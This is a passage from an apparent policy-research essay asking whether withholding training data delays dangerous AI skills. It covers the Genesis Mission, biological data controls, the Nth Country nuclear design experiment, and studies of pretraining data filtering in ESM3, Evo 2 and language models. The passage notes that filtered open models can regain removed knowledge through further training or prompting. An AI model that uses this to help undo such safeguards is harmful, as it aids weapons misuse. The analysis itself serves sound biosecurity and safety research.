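One part of the mission goes further than sharing with partners. In August 2026 the department and the company Arcee AI announced Genesis-Science-1, a model whose weights they plan to release openly. The Department of Energy (2026) invited laboratories, universities and companies to contribute much of what Forethought had recommended: scientific text and code, expert demonstrations, graded tasks, scoring rubrics, and tests kept out of training. It especially wanted work that standard AI evaluations represent poorly. Contributors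 specify how others may handle their material.

The Department of Energy's *About Genesis-Science-1* describes a plan to train the model in practice environments that recreate the mess a scientist might inherit, such as ageing code, conflicting logs and a half-finished set of simulations. Published papers leave out this sort of record. The model has to decide which result to trust and what to try next, and experts judge whether its conclusion is sound.

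The mission's output so far is mostly projects and infrastructure. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026) reports a first-year total of 297 projects. The latest 12 large awards total $159 million. One is for expanding a database of RNA structures fivefold so that models can help engineer resilient crops and useful microbes. In July 2026, scientists were still using early prototypes of the department's *American Science Cloud*, which is meant to connect the data, models and computers.

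Darío Gil, the mission's director, told Wilkinson that a "huge amount of effort" was still needed to make existing datasets ready for AI. Funding is also a problem. Both chambers of Congress rejected a $1.2 billion budget request for the department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft would allow roughly $468 million for Genesis-related work. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) notes that Gil has also had to rebut reports that the office is diverting research funds to the mission. Genesis shows that a state can organise this kind of sharing, but counts of projects and partners don't measure how much sooner an AI skill arrived.

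### Biological data as a strategic asset

Biology offers better evidence that data can determine when a skill arrives. The National Academies report contrasts biology with chess and Go, where a program can improve without more data because the rules are fully known. The rules of biology are mostly unknown, so models have to learn them from large datasets. If that is right, biological data are closer to a complement to other inputs than a substitute for them.

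The report recommends that US research agencies treat their biological databases as strategic assets. They should pay for public datasets in formats that AI can use, work with companies to generate more, and maintain them for the long term. They should also record where each item came from, since someone could plant false results in a public database and cause errors in models trained on it.

The best precedent is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. It learned from about 200,000 structures that scientists had worked out by experiment and deposited in the Protein Data Bank over decades, so the data were already available when AI methods became good enough. IFP's *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission* traces that collection to Brookhaven, an Energy Department laboratory.

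That is encouraging for anyone who wants to prepare data for a skill AI does not yet have. But AlphaFold had the unusual advantages of data in a standard format and experiments that could show whether a prediction was right. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a commentary on the National Academies report, points out that most biological data are scattered and inconsistent. Judd warns that Genesis could reproduce this fragmentation because agencies are gathering biological data without coordinated rules. Records of negotiations and arms inspections are probably even further from the Protein Data Bank's standard.

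### Opening data for national advantage

The National Academies want strategic data to be publicly accessible. Others use "strategic" to mean giving an advantage over rivals. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Treat Biological Data as a Strategic Resource* says the United States needs better data to "cement its global lead". An essay in War on the Rocks quotes the commission's view that dominance will "hinge on who controls the most complete, accurate, and secure biological datasets".

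The Genesis order belongs in the second camp. It describes a race for global technology dominance and compares the mission to the Manhattan Project. Its six priority fields include semiconductors, biotechnology and nuclear energy, but not verification or negotiation. Its only sentence on international collaboration directs the president's science adviser to look for opportunities "to the extent appropriate".

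Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026) reports that a $1 billion information-sharing partnership with Japan has followed. But Japan is an ally, and an arms treaty would need data that rivals are willing to share. So Genesis is good evidence that governments will open data when they expect to gain from it, but only weak evidence that they will do so for the sake of cooperation.

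Forethought would reply that nobody has to wait for a government. A university or foundation could publish a benchmark for negotiation tools next month. But only governments can declassify diplomatic cables or satellite images, so their motives matter a great deal where those are the missing data.

### Speeding up the wrong skill

Opening data to speed up one skill may also speed up another that nobody intended. Measurements of how mutations change a virus could help vaccine designers, but they could also help someone trying to make the virus more dangerous, which is why the Biosecurity Data Levels would restrict them. The National Academies argue that nobody can identify the risky data points in advance. This is usually an objection to withholding data, but it applies equally to opening data, because risky points could be released unnoticed.

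Releasing a model's weights can also undo the vetting of people who use the data, as Pannu warned about pathogen data. Applications to contribute to Genesis-Science-1 go through five stages of review: scientific fit, rights and handling, readiness of experts and evaluations, technical integration, and final selection. No stage is specifically for misuse, though "rights and handling" could include a check for it.

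Cooperative tools have their own dangers. Forethought warns that better coordination could help a small group take power from everyone else. Tools that make promises binding could make threats binding too, and so encourage extortion.

Good training material may also improve everything at once. Practice in repairing code and recovering from failed experiments could help a weapons designer as much as an inspector. Suppose a dataset adds 10 points to verification but 6 to weapons design. Verification then gains only 4 points on weapons design, or about 3.4 months at the current pace, so if weapons design had a six-month head start, it would still be ahead. The best data for changing which skill arrives first are therefore narrow, such as labelled images of a particular kind of site, even though broader data would do more for science.

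### How long the lead lasts

A specialised tool may lose its lead when the next general model comes out. Forethought accepts that this applies to scaffolding, but thinks building it can still be worthwhile if the gain comes during a critical period or helps people produce more data. Datasets and tests should stay useful for longer because developers can reuse them on the next model. The National Academies report notes that developers get the most competitive systems by starting from a general model and specialising it. An archive can therefore give each new general model an advantage, as long as it contains information the model hasn't already learned.

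Slow data preparation is the weak point of the Genesis approach. Gil calls the mission "a decade-long endeavor", and much of the department's data was not ready after the first year. At the current pace, general models gain 14 points a year, more than the 10 points the dataset adds in the earlier example. Genesis-Science-1 will have to compete with the general models available when it is finished, not those of August 2026. If it falls behind them, its practice environments and tests may be more valuable than the model itself, since the laboratories could use them to train or evaluate a stronger one.

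## The case that general capability overcomes scarce data

Sceptics of data controls can accept that a model without pathogen data or diplomatic records starts out worse at tasks that depend on them, and still expect the handicap to be temporary, because a more capable model has more ways to obtain the missing material or do without it. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expects other inputs to hold intelligence back heavily at first, but thinks that over time intelligence "increasingly routes around" them. His essay is about what AI could do for the world rather than data controls, but the same reasoning applies to them.

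If general capability and data are complements, more capability adds nothing once data are the limit. The sceptics' answer is that the limit itself moves. Suppose each extra point of general capability raises the level that the data allow by s points, because the model learns more from what it has or finds a replacement for what it lacks. A skill that lies some distance above the current limit then arrives after

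delay = distance ÷ (s × yearly gain)

If the distance is 10 index points and AI gains 14 points a year, the delay is about 17 months when s is 0.5 and about seven years when s is 0.1. A restriction holds until somebody obtains the data only if s is zero. Controls also fail if any developer finds a way around the shortage that works.

### Skills with little to withhold

Some skills, such as mathematics, never needed scarce data. Much of computer security doesn't need it either, because cryptography is largely public mathematics, and anyone looking for flaws in widely used software can usually get a copy, attack it and see at once whether the attack worked.

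*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that missing data will hold AI back in most fields, but makes an exception for coding. A programmer's work is text, so a model that learns to produce the text has learned to do the work. Organisations can make themselves harder to attack by hiding their source code and the layout of their networks, but this doesn't stop a model from learning how to attack.

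### Transfer from related fields

A model can make up for missing data on a skill if it has practised something similar, but only if it can learn most parts of the skill elsewhere. For example, an AI inspector could learn to spot new buildings from ordinary satellite images, but it might never learn from them what a disguised weapons site looks like.

AI companies' spending offers some evidence about how far skills transfer between tasks. Epoch AI notes that developers are investing heavily in specialised data, including practice environments for particular industries, and thinks this may be better evidence against a single deep ability than benchmark scores are. According to Reed, Mechanize, which makes such environments, describes each one as a week's work by an engineer to fix a single failure in a leading model. Reed thinks companies would have demonstrated broad transfer by now if they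 had achieved it. The spending is weaker evidence than it seems, because a company might pay for specialised data even if most of a model's skill came from transfer, as long as its customers valued the last few points of accuracy. And if transfer is weak, companies may still be able to buy the missing examples from experts.

### Inferring what nobody published

Removing a fact from the training data may leave many hints about it behind. Treutlein and colleagues tested whether a language model could recover a withheld fact from such hints in *Connecting the Dots* (2024). They gave five cities code names, so that Paris became "City 50337", and trained GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements per city describing its position relative to known places at least 2,000 km away. No statement gave the city's real name. The model was then consistently better than the baseline at naming the city, its country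 and its food, without seeing the statements again or reasoning in writing.

This was possible because three distances can identify a city's location. One puts it somewhere on a circle, a second usually leaves two candidate points, and a third rules one out. Inference of this kind therefore requires hints that together rule out the alternatives. The task was also easier because the model already knew about Paris and only had to recognise it, whereas it would have to construct an unpublished weapon design from scratch. In a task closer to construction, the model saw only pairs of inputs and outputs and had to state the mathematical function that linked them. It succeeded for some simple functions but not for others.

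GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both models attempted, as the sceptics would expect, and today's models are far more capable than either. But performance was unreliable, particularly when the smaller model had to learn a complex structure. These results don't show whether a stronger model could piece together a secret from a few dozen faint hints instead of thousands of accurate ones.

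### Learning from less data

Developers had little reason to use data sparingly while web text was plentiful. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, point out that the computing power used for pre-training, the first and broadest stage of training, grows about fourfold a year, while web text grows about 3%. They asked how good a model could get from a fixed 200 million tokens, or word fragments, with no limit on computing power.

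With the usual methods, repeating the text too often or making the model too large eventually made the model worse, because it overfitted, learning the quirks of its training text. They prevented this with up to 30 times the usual weight decay, a setting that discourages overfitting, and then averaged the predictions of several separately trained models. They estimate that the standard method would need 5.17 times as much data to match their best result. In another experiment, which gave models extra training on mathematical web pages, their method did better with 4 billion tokens than the default did with the full 73 billion, which they report as a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency.

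Savings like these would weaken a partial restriction. If the 5.17-fold figure applied to pathogen data, a developer with a fifth of a dataset could do about as well as one who used standard methods on all of it, so a leak or a small independent collection would be much more useful. It is far from certain that the figure would apply, because the experiments used small models, and web pages about mathematics probably repeat one another more than laboratory measurements do.

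Reed's more basic objection is that for most tasks the relevant data do not exist, so more efficient learning would not help. The web is full of advice about negotiating or running a company, but it has few step-by-step records of people doing these things. He compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games, and says that Claude writes well about the board game Dominion but is not great at playing it.

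### Synthetic data and simulation

When real examples are missing, a developer can generate artificial ones or let the model practise in a simulator. This worked for Go, whose rules are fully known. For other tasks, somebody has to understand the task well enough to build the simulator and score the results. Reed doubts that even automated AI researchers could do this for skills they don't yet understand. Grading can mislead in coding too. Reed cites a finding that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a test of software repair.

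Nuclear weapons designers have used simulation for decades, and their experience supports him. According to research cited in Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in a CIA journal, 10 to 30% of US nuclear tests were done to check the computer models rather than a particular weapon. Designers were often happy if a result came within 25% of the prediction. So the simulations depended on data from real explosions, which a newcomer lacks.

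### Agents that obtain the missing data

Amodei argues that AI will produce the data it lacks. In *Machines of Loving Grace* he imagines a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments and runs them by controlling laboratory robots or instructing people. He thinks that a few new tools and measurement techniques drive much of the progress in biology, and that a much larger number of talented researchers could discover them ten times as fast. One of his reasons is that scientists could often have made these discoveries years earlier. For example, they had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes in general.

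An agent might also find a neglected archive, or ask the people who hold one. But obtaining new measurements requires equipment, materials, money and often human helpers. It also takes time, because cells and animals take time to grow and many experiments depend on the results of earlier ones. Amodei accepts that some of this time may be irreducible. These needs give anyone trying to stop a dangerous skill a chance to intervene, since a laboratory is harder to hide than a download and suppliers can refuse orders.

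### The Nth Country Experiment

The sceptics' best historical precedent is the Nth Country Experiment. In 1964 the Livermore laboratory in California, which designs US nuclear weapons, set out to learn whether a small country could design one without access to secret information. "Nth country" was then the term for whichever state would get the bomb next.

The laboratory began with two physicists who had just finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They had studied subjects such as liquid helium, and none had worked on weapons. Nautilus' *How three students designed an atomic bomb* says the laboratory chose them for their ignorance of weapons.

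*Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969) describes the experiment's rules. The physicists could read anything unclassified. Laboratory staff ran calculations and experiments for them, but used only techniques from the open literature and did not volunteer information. The physicists and the supervising committee communicated only in writing, so that nobody could reveal a secret by showing surprise. By December 1966 the physicists had a final design, after about three person-years of work, almost half of which they spent writing it up.

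The laboratory declared the experiment a success. A State Department memo published by the National Security Archive (2025) calls the design "workable". Dobson remembered a senior weapons designer telling the pair that the explosion would have been "on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima".

The historian Alex Wellerstein was not convinced, noting in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)* (2012) that the official evaluation was mostly blacked out and that one surviving passage described confidence in the expected yield as unwarranted. His hunch was that the design would yield a few kilotons at most. He also found no sign in the main report that anyone but the physicists expected the design to work. The 1969 report, which came out later, weakens that point, because Frank states in it that the experiment succeeded. But the censors removed the results of the simulated test,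 so outsiders still cannot tell what counted as success.

Even a complete success would have covered only part of the problem. Dobson and colleagues explain that the laboratory excluded the production of nuclear materials, engineering and fabrication. One estimate from the project was that a plant to make the nuclear material would cost $60 million and need several hundred staff. The physicists also had Livermore's computers, two decades of published research and the knowledge that a bomb was possible. Frank doubted that just any three physicists could have done it, and rated these three in the top quarter of American physics PhDs.

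The experiment is good evidence that able people can replace secret documents with public ones and hard thinking, at least for a task they can finish on paper. An AI system that combined the knowledge of many such physicists would presumably need less than three years. Someone would still have to build what it designed, a problem that Livermore set aside.

### Can people forget how to build the bomb?

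In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argue that knowledge of nuclear weapons is much less secure than people assume, because designers rely heavily on tacit knowledge. They argue that if designers retired without training successors, the weapons would in an important sense be uninvented, and a later generation would have to reinvent them.

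Their evidence includes early copies of the atomic bomb. In 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American bomb. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper summary of their work, recounts that Soviet scientists set out simply to copy the bomb and still needed four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to build the original. Britain also took longer, although several of its scientists had worked on the American bomb. It is hard to say how much of the delay was due to a lack of tacit knowledge, because the Soviet Union also had to produce plutonium in a country that the war had devastated.

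Dennis offers a case without that complication. When Livermore opened in 1952, its designers had all the written knowledge of Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, yet their first two tests failed. They had also chosen new materials and techniques, so inexperience was not the only reason for the failures. Frank called the Nth Country Experiment a success, but he told officials that most technical people would find it much harder to transfer understanding than blueprints.

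These findings conflict less than they seem to. The physicists at Livermore produced a design, and the failures and delays came when people tried to build something that worked. Mackenzie and Spinardi also concede that someone willing to take short cuts might build a crude device reasonably quickly. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge will probably make a programme fail more often, cost more and take longer, but is unlikely to stop it. On that reading, the lack causes a delay, as the sceptics say, but the delay lasts years.

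Skills can also stop being tacit. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method of copying DNA. At first it worked only for technicians with "golden hands", but laboratories now do it with a machine they buy. How far this has happened with dangerous biological work is still disputed.

### What greater intelligence cannot work out

The main reply to the sceptics is that for some skills s is zero or close to it. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, tiny errors grow exponentially until a forecast is useless. Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue in *Superintelligence is not omniscience* that this limits how well any intelligence can predict such systems, because nobody can measure the starting point perfectly. After about ten days, weather simulations do worse than a guess from historical averages.

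AI Impacts' *You can't predict a game of pinball* puts numbers on the idea. Uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a disk:

uncertainty after n bounces = starting uncertainty × 5ⁿ

After 12 bounces the error has grown 244 million times, so an error the size of an atom becomes as wide as a disk. Measuring a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only about four bounces.

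Intelligence is still useful in chaotic systems. One commenter on the Heninger and Johnson post observed that a good pinball player keeps the ball where the flippers can control it, without predicting the whole game. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* accepts the limits on prediction but argues that they wouldn't stop a superintelligence from outsmarting people. An engineer can avoid unpredictable designs, or build one and measure what happens. The second option requires an experiment, so an unpredictable design can't be worked out by theory alone. Amodei makes a similar point about particle physicists, who have many theories and too little data to choose between them. Even superintelligent physicists might not do much better until somebody built a bigger accelerator.

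Another government's private limits are hard to discover for a different reason. Suppose a president has privately decided to accept either 10 inspections a year or 20, and would have said and done exactly the same things in public in both cases. Bayes' rule, which gives the effect that evidence should have on beliefs, says that

new odds of 20 over 10 = old odds × (chance of the evidence if 20 ÷ chance of the evidence if 10)

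Here the fraction is 1, so the public record changes nothing, no matter how capable the system reading it is. Real leaders are less careful than this, and an AI system may notice clues that people miss. But a government that expects such scrutiny can hide its clues or plant false ones.

Reed's argument about markets suggests that the fact may not even exist yet. People often reveal what they want only by choosing, so nobody can simulate their choices beforehand. A government may similarly not decide its limit until somebody makes a real offer.

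### Which observations would favour each side

The most direct test would track the gap on one skill over several generations of models. A developer could train two versions of each model, one with a restricted dataset and one without it, and test both on that skill. If, within a year or so, models trained without the data match the earlier score of the version trained with it, the sceptics are right about that skill. If their scores flatten while the general index keeps rising, s is near zero and the restriction blocks further progress on the skill.

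A change in the general capability factor would be weaker evidence, because the factor covers only skills that people already test. Krakauer found that the factor's share of the variance on four benchmarks fell from 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% among those released after September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. If the fall is real, skills are becoming less correlated, and data for each one may matter more. But the 64% figure comes from only four models, so the analysis needs repeating with many more.

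Historians could help test how well AI systems infer each side's private limits in a negotiation. Governments have declassified the instructions they gave to negotiators in some past talks. A researcher could give a system only what was public at the time, ask it to estimate each side's limits, and compare the estimates with the archives. The system must not have been trained on those archives or on accounts based on them, which rules out most of the famous cases. If better models came steadily closer to the truth, the sceptics would have a strong case even for facts that governments tried to hide. If the estimates stopped improving well short of the truth, the missing information would have to come from someone who knew it.

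## Whether leaving data out of training leaves a lasting gap

Some developers have deliberately trained AI models without certain data, which lets researchers measure the effect of leaving it out. A gap in the finished model would support data controls less than it might seem to, because someone could close the gap with further training or a user could supply the missing information in a prompt. The experiments had different results for each of these situations, though people often treat evidence that a skill is absent at first as evidence that it will stay absent in them too.

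### What ESM3 and Evo 2 lost

The clearest figures come from the protein model ESM3, because its developers trained a small version with and without a data filter, using the same amount of computing power. For the filtered version, which they released openly, they removed 10.6 million sequences, well under 1% of the training data. These sequences resembled viral proteins or proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous agents and toxins. The developers also deleted the keywords associated with viruses and toxins, 14% of the total, from the vocabulary that lets users request a type of protein.

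The developers then tested both versions on 217 laboratory datasets that record how single mutations change a protein's performance, 28 of them on viral proteins. A model that has learned what a family of proteins looks like should assign a lower probability to a mutation that breaks the protein than to a harmless one. The developers therefore ranked the mutations by the probability the model assigned them, and compared that ranking with the one from the laboratory results. They also scored the model's predictions of viral proteins' shapes on a scale from 0 to 1.

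| Test | Unfiltered version | Filtered version |
|---|---|---|
| Effects of mutations on viral proteins (rank correlation) | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Effects of mutations on other proteins (rank correlation) | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Shapes of viral proteins (score from 0 to 1) | 0.60 | 0.56 |

Filtering the training data reduced the model's ability to predict the effects of mutations on viral proteins by about two-fifths. The model then did only as well as a standard table of how often one amino acid replaces another, which contains nothing about any particular protein family. Its predictions for other proteins hardly changed. It also got only slightly worse at a closely related skill, predicting the shapes of viral proteins, probably because they fold according to the same physics as other proteins.

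The DNA model Evo 2 learned from 9 trillion base pairs, the units of DNA, according to *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026). Its developers left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include humans, other animals and plants. *The time window before biological AI spreads* reports that this made the model worse at handling such sequences and weakened its later predictions about human viruses. ScienceBlog reports that it did no better than chance on some tasks involving the excluded viruses. When asked for such viruses, it produced only random DNA, according to BioNews' *Evo 2 marks first year as the largest fully open biological AI*.

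These results show that the skill was absent, but not how much of the weakness came from the exclusion. Protein models do badly on viruses even when their training data include them, so measuring the effect of exclusion takes a matched model like ESM3's. In *Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models*, Bigot, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) studied a family of models whose training data had about 119 groups of similar cellular proteins for every viral group. They hid 15% of each protein and had the models fill it in. A model with 300 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) met their standard on about 5% of proteins from human viruses, and one with 6 billion met it on about 17%.

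The improvement was very uneven. Larger models did much better on retroviruses, and Bigot and colleagues suggest this is because many retroviral proteins have relatives in ordinary cells, so the models had in effect already trained on them. Several other virus families stayed mostly below the standard even at 6 billion parameters. Greater size made up for scarce data mainly where the training data contained similar proteins. This fits the idea that general capability helps through transfer.

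### How a filter works and what it costs

Biologists label their sequences by organism, which makes viruses fairly easy to remove. Language models train on unlabelled web pages, so a developer first has to find the unwanted ones. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this for text related to biological threats. They searched for a list of telltale terms, and more than 90% of documents contained too few of them to need further checking. A classifier, a small model that sorts text into categories, then checked the remaining documents and kept the harmless ones. It used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the language model.

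For the main stage of training, the researchers filtered the data with the word list alone, which removed 8.4% of documents, many of them presumably harmless. They saw no loss of ability outside biology on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension. But they concede that removing so much text might change a model in ways that standard tests don't detect.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens and kept the rest of each document. This reduced the unwanted skill as much as removing whole documents did, and it harmed related skills less. However, when they added errors to an accurate classifier's labels, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. A developer can compensate by removing anything that looks suspicious, but the model then gets somewhat worse at everything.

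Filtering may also hurt performance more as computing power grows. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that, with enough computing power, not filtering works best. That study concerns filters for quality, which typically discard far more text than a filter for one hazard. Still, if a company has more computing power than text to train on, losing 8% of its documents might affect its models more than it affected those of O'Brien's team.

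Developers have published little about whether they filter training data for particular dangers. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading companies had mentioned removing harmful content, but none gave precise details of what it removed or how well the filtering worked. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes filters for sexual content and personal data, and leaves filters for specific harms to future work.

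### How large the gap is at first

For *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from training data. They compared six classifiers for finding this text. The most accurate was a large language model with written instructions, but running it on all the training data would have cost too much, so they used a much smaller model that was almost as accurate. When they had the large model re-check what the small one had flagged, the filter stopped working, and the trained model did slightly better on the harmful questions than a model trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that the artificial documents they had used to compare the classifiers were too unlike real web pages.

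With the best filter, accuracy on multiple-choice questions about weapons-related knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on harmless tests. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing, though the model knew little to begin with. After allowing for guesses, the drop equals about 5 index points on a test with the slope of 0.085 used earlier. If general capability can substitute for the missing text, progress at 14 points a year would make up the drop in about four and a half months.

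O'Brien's team found a larger effect in models with 6.9 billion parameters. They used biology questions from the same test, WMDP, which experts wrote as a harmless proxy for dangerous knowledge. A model could score 46% by always picking the longest answer, so the team dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model never sees the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance.

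A score at chance doesn't show how far behind a model is, because a model that narrowly misses the answers and one that has learned nothing about the subject can both get it. Rathi and Radford avoided this problem by measuring how well models predicted medical text. They chose medicine because the models they were able to train, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show dangerous skills. They calculated that an unfiltered model would predict medical text as well as their largest filtered model with about a thirtieth of the computing power if they had removed whole documents, and less than a seven-thousandth if they had removed tokens.

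The handicap grew with the size of the model, which is the opposite of what a sceptic of data controls would predict. A rough calculation gives an idea of its length. If filtered and unfiltered models gained equally from extra computing power, then

years to catch up = log(handicap) ÷ log(yearly growth in computing power)

At the fourfold yearly growth mentioned earlier, a 30-fold handicap would last about two and a half years, and a 7,000-fold handicap more than six. Catching up by adding computing power would take even longer, because filtered models gained less from it. Better training methods could shorten the delay, and it would disappear if a rival developer didn't filter.

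Medicine may also be unusually easy to filter. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), filtering seems to work better against broad domains of knowledge than against narrower behaviours. O'Brien's team suggests this is because precise facts come from a small share of documents, whereas a tendency such as rudeness doesn't depend on precise knowledge, so removing the worst examples may not prevent it. If so, a filter could remove facts about a particular pathogen more easily than a general ability to work out why an experiment failed.

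The evidence so far suggests that a model can recognise a dangerous subject and refuse to help with it even if its training data left that subject out. The filtered version of ESM3 still represented viral proteins differently from cellular ones. When trained to refuse medical questions, Rathi and Radford's token-filtered models refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model did, and still answered ordinary questions. Models filtered by removing whole documents did less well, because they also refused many harmless requests.

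### Whether the gap survives further training

Further training is a serious threat to any model that people can download, because they can change it however they like. O'Brien's team continued training their filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of text about the missing subject. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as well as models that had learned the material and then been trained to suppress it. Even training on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid the suppression, but it had no effect on the filtered models. This difference is hard to explain unless the filtered models lacked the knowledge.

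The resistance is limited, though. The team says that 300 million tokens is not very much in absolute terms, and that anyone who can do a little further training could probably do more. It thinks finding good material may be the harder part. Building the WMDP tests and their accompanying texts cost more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material might be harder to assemble.

Results from other models also suggest that the gap can close. Bloomfield and colleagues report that Evo 2 later regained some of its ability to make predictions about human viruses. Rathi and Radford's larger models started with a larger gap but needed less further training, as a share of their original training, to close it.

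How long a filter works probably depends on who else can get the data. Filtering is therefore a weak substitute for controlling access to the data, but the two could work well together. A developer who holds the data could also train a full version for vetted users. Rathi and Radford expect this to take fairly little compute, because most of a filter's effect comes early in training.

### Whether the user can supply the missing information

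Filtering the training data did almost nothing to stop a model from using information in its prompt. O'Brien's team wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when they were given the abstract. Anyone with the right document could therefore get around the data bottleneck that filtering had created.

This test was easy for the models, however, because the team designed the questions so that a non-expert with the abstract could answer them. The questions therefore tested reading more than biological skill. A fact fits easily in a prompt, but a skill that a model would normally learn from thousands of examples may not. Rathi and Radford warn that very capable models might learn such skills from a few examples, perhaps found with a search tool, though their experiments don't test this.

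The team also points out that the model may not add much if a person can find the right paper and read it without AI. That is true for a single fact, but less so for a task that requires combining hundreds of papers. Training a filtered model to disrupt its own processing of the subject made it worse at using the abstracts, though no combination of safeguards held up in every test.

A company that keeps control of its model could train it without the sensitive material, keep that material in a separate database, and connect the database only for trusted users. A vaccine researcher would have the information when needed, while other users would have a model that had never learned it.

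### Sequences or functional data

The Biosecurity Data Levels are based on the assumption that functional data matter most for dangerous skills. The exclusions from ESM3 and Evo 2 do not test that assumption, because the developers removed mostly sequences. If anything, the results show that a model can learn something about function from ordinary viral sequences. The unfiltered version of ESM3 made its predictions about mutations without training on the laboratory measurements, and a simpler statistical method that compares related sequences made even better predictions.

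Sequence data alone can also be enough for design. *Semantic design of functional de novo genes from a genomic language model* describes Evo 1.5, which was trained on about 80,000 genomes of bacteria and similar microbes, plus more than 2 million sequences from the viruses and small loops of DNA found in them. The training data included no laboratory measurements of what the sequences do, yet researchers used the model to design genes that worked. In later work with the Evo models, researchers generated whole genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Sixteen of them produced working viruses, a success rate of about 5.6%.

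That is strong evidence that models can learn something about function without functional data, but weaker evidence that they could design a human pandemic virus. Chan and colleagues cite work showing that Evo 2's working designs stayed close to known sequences. They also know of no published study in which AI designed a new human pathogen and a laboratory confirmed the result. A dangerous virus would need several traits at once, such as efficient spread and the ability to evade immunity, and a virus that works in bacteria hasn't been shown to have any of them.

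The weak results on viruses fit this more cautious view. Even with viral sequences in its training data, ESM3 ranked mutations much less accurately for viral proteins than for others. *Evaluating variant effect prediction across viruses* presents more than 340,000 variants of 45 viral proteins for testing such predictions. It warns that fast-evolving proteins, especially those that the immune system recognises, are particularly hard for prediction models. These are among the proteins for which good functional data might help most, but poor predictions from sequences don't prove that functional data would fix the problem.

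Bloomfield and colleagues call for experiments that systematically include and exclude particular datasets. Researchers could begin with harmless proteins that already have plenty of laboratory measurements. They could train one model on sequences alone and another on the same sequences plus the measurements, then compare the two on proteins that neither was trained on.

### The experiment that would decide

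So far, training data on a skill seem to fall somewhere between a substitute for general capability and a true complement to it. Rathi and Radford's filtered models kept getting better at medicine, which would not have happened if the data were a pure complement. They still fell further behind unfiltered models, so general capability did not fully make up for the missing data. In the sceptics' formula, s, the gain in the skill for each extra point of general capability, was above zero but too small to close the gap.

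A gap can therefore widen while a restriction is failing. Suppose an unfiltered model starts 10 points ahead of a filtered one and gains 14 points a year, while the filtered model gains 7. After two years the gap has grown to 24 points, but the filtered model passed the unfiltered model's starting level after about 17 months. If that level was enough to do serious harm, the restriction delayed the danger by only those 17 months. If the danger instead depended on attackers being ahead of defenders, and only the defenders had the data, the wider gap would reduce it.

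The paired-model test proposed earlier would be decisive if it covered models from under a billion parameters to well beyond 7 billion, where Rathi and Radford think the next studies should go. Researchers should use a harmless subject and test each model as trained, after a fixed amount of further training, and with reference material in the prompt. If the filtered models levelled off in all three tests, that would be strong evidence of a complement. If they levelled off as trained but recovered with reference material in the prompt, that would suggest the restriction had only moved the bottleneck from training to use.

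Some of the filtered models should also keep a small, known amount of the unwanted material, because real filters miss some of it. Rathi and Radford suspect the benefit of filtering might grow with model size up to a point and then shrink, once models can learn from the few examples that slip through. Results from models with 1.8 billion parameters can't rule this out for systems many times larger. For biological models, researchers would also need to vary functional data and sequences separately at each size. If the advantage of functional data shrank as models grew and saw more sequences, the highest Biosecurity Data Levels would only delay a dangerous skill. If the advantage lasted, they could hold the skill back for as long as the data stayed scarce.

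## Whether laboratory know-how still limits weapons work

Filters and data controls limit what a model knows. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon also needs the tacit knowledge to do the work in a laboratory. If that knowledge takes years to acquire, the need for it could delay an attack even after AI models had learned everything in print. Specialists disagree about how large this obstacle is, and researchers have begun to measure it by having beginners do laboratory work with and without AI.

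### Kinds of tacit knowledge

Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, describes tacit knowledge held by individuals, teams and organisations. An experienced technician has personal knowledge from years of practice, and may not know which habits make an experiment work. A newcomer can acquire this knowledge only by working alongside the technician for a long time. A team that has worked together has communal knowledge that no member fully holds, and most of it disappears when the team splits up. An organisation's knowledge lies in its routines, such as how it divides work and how staff pass on what they learn.

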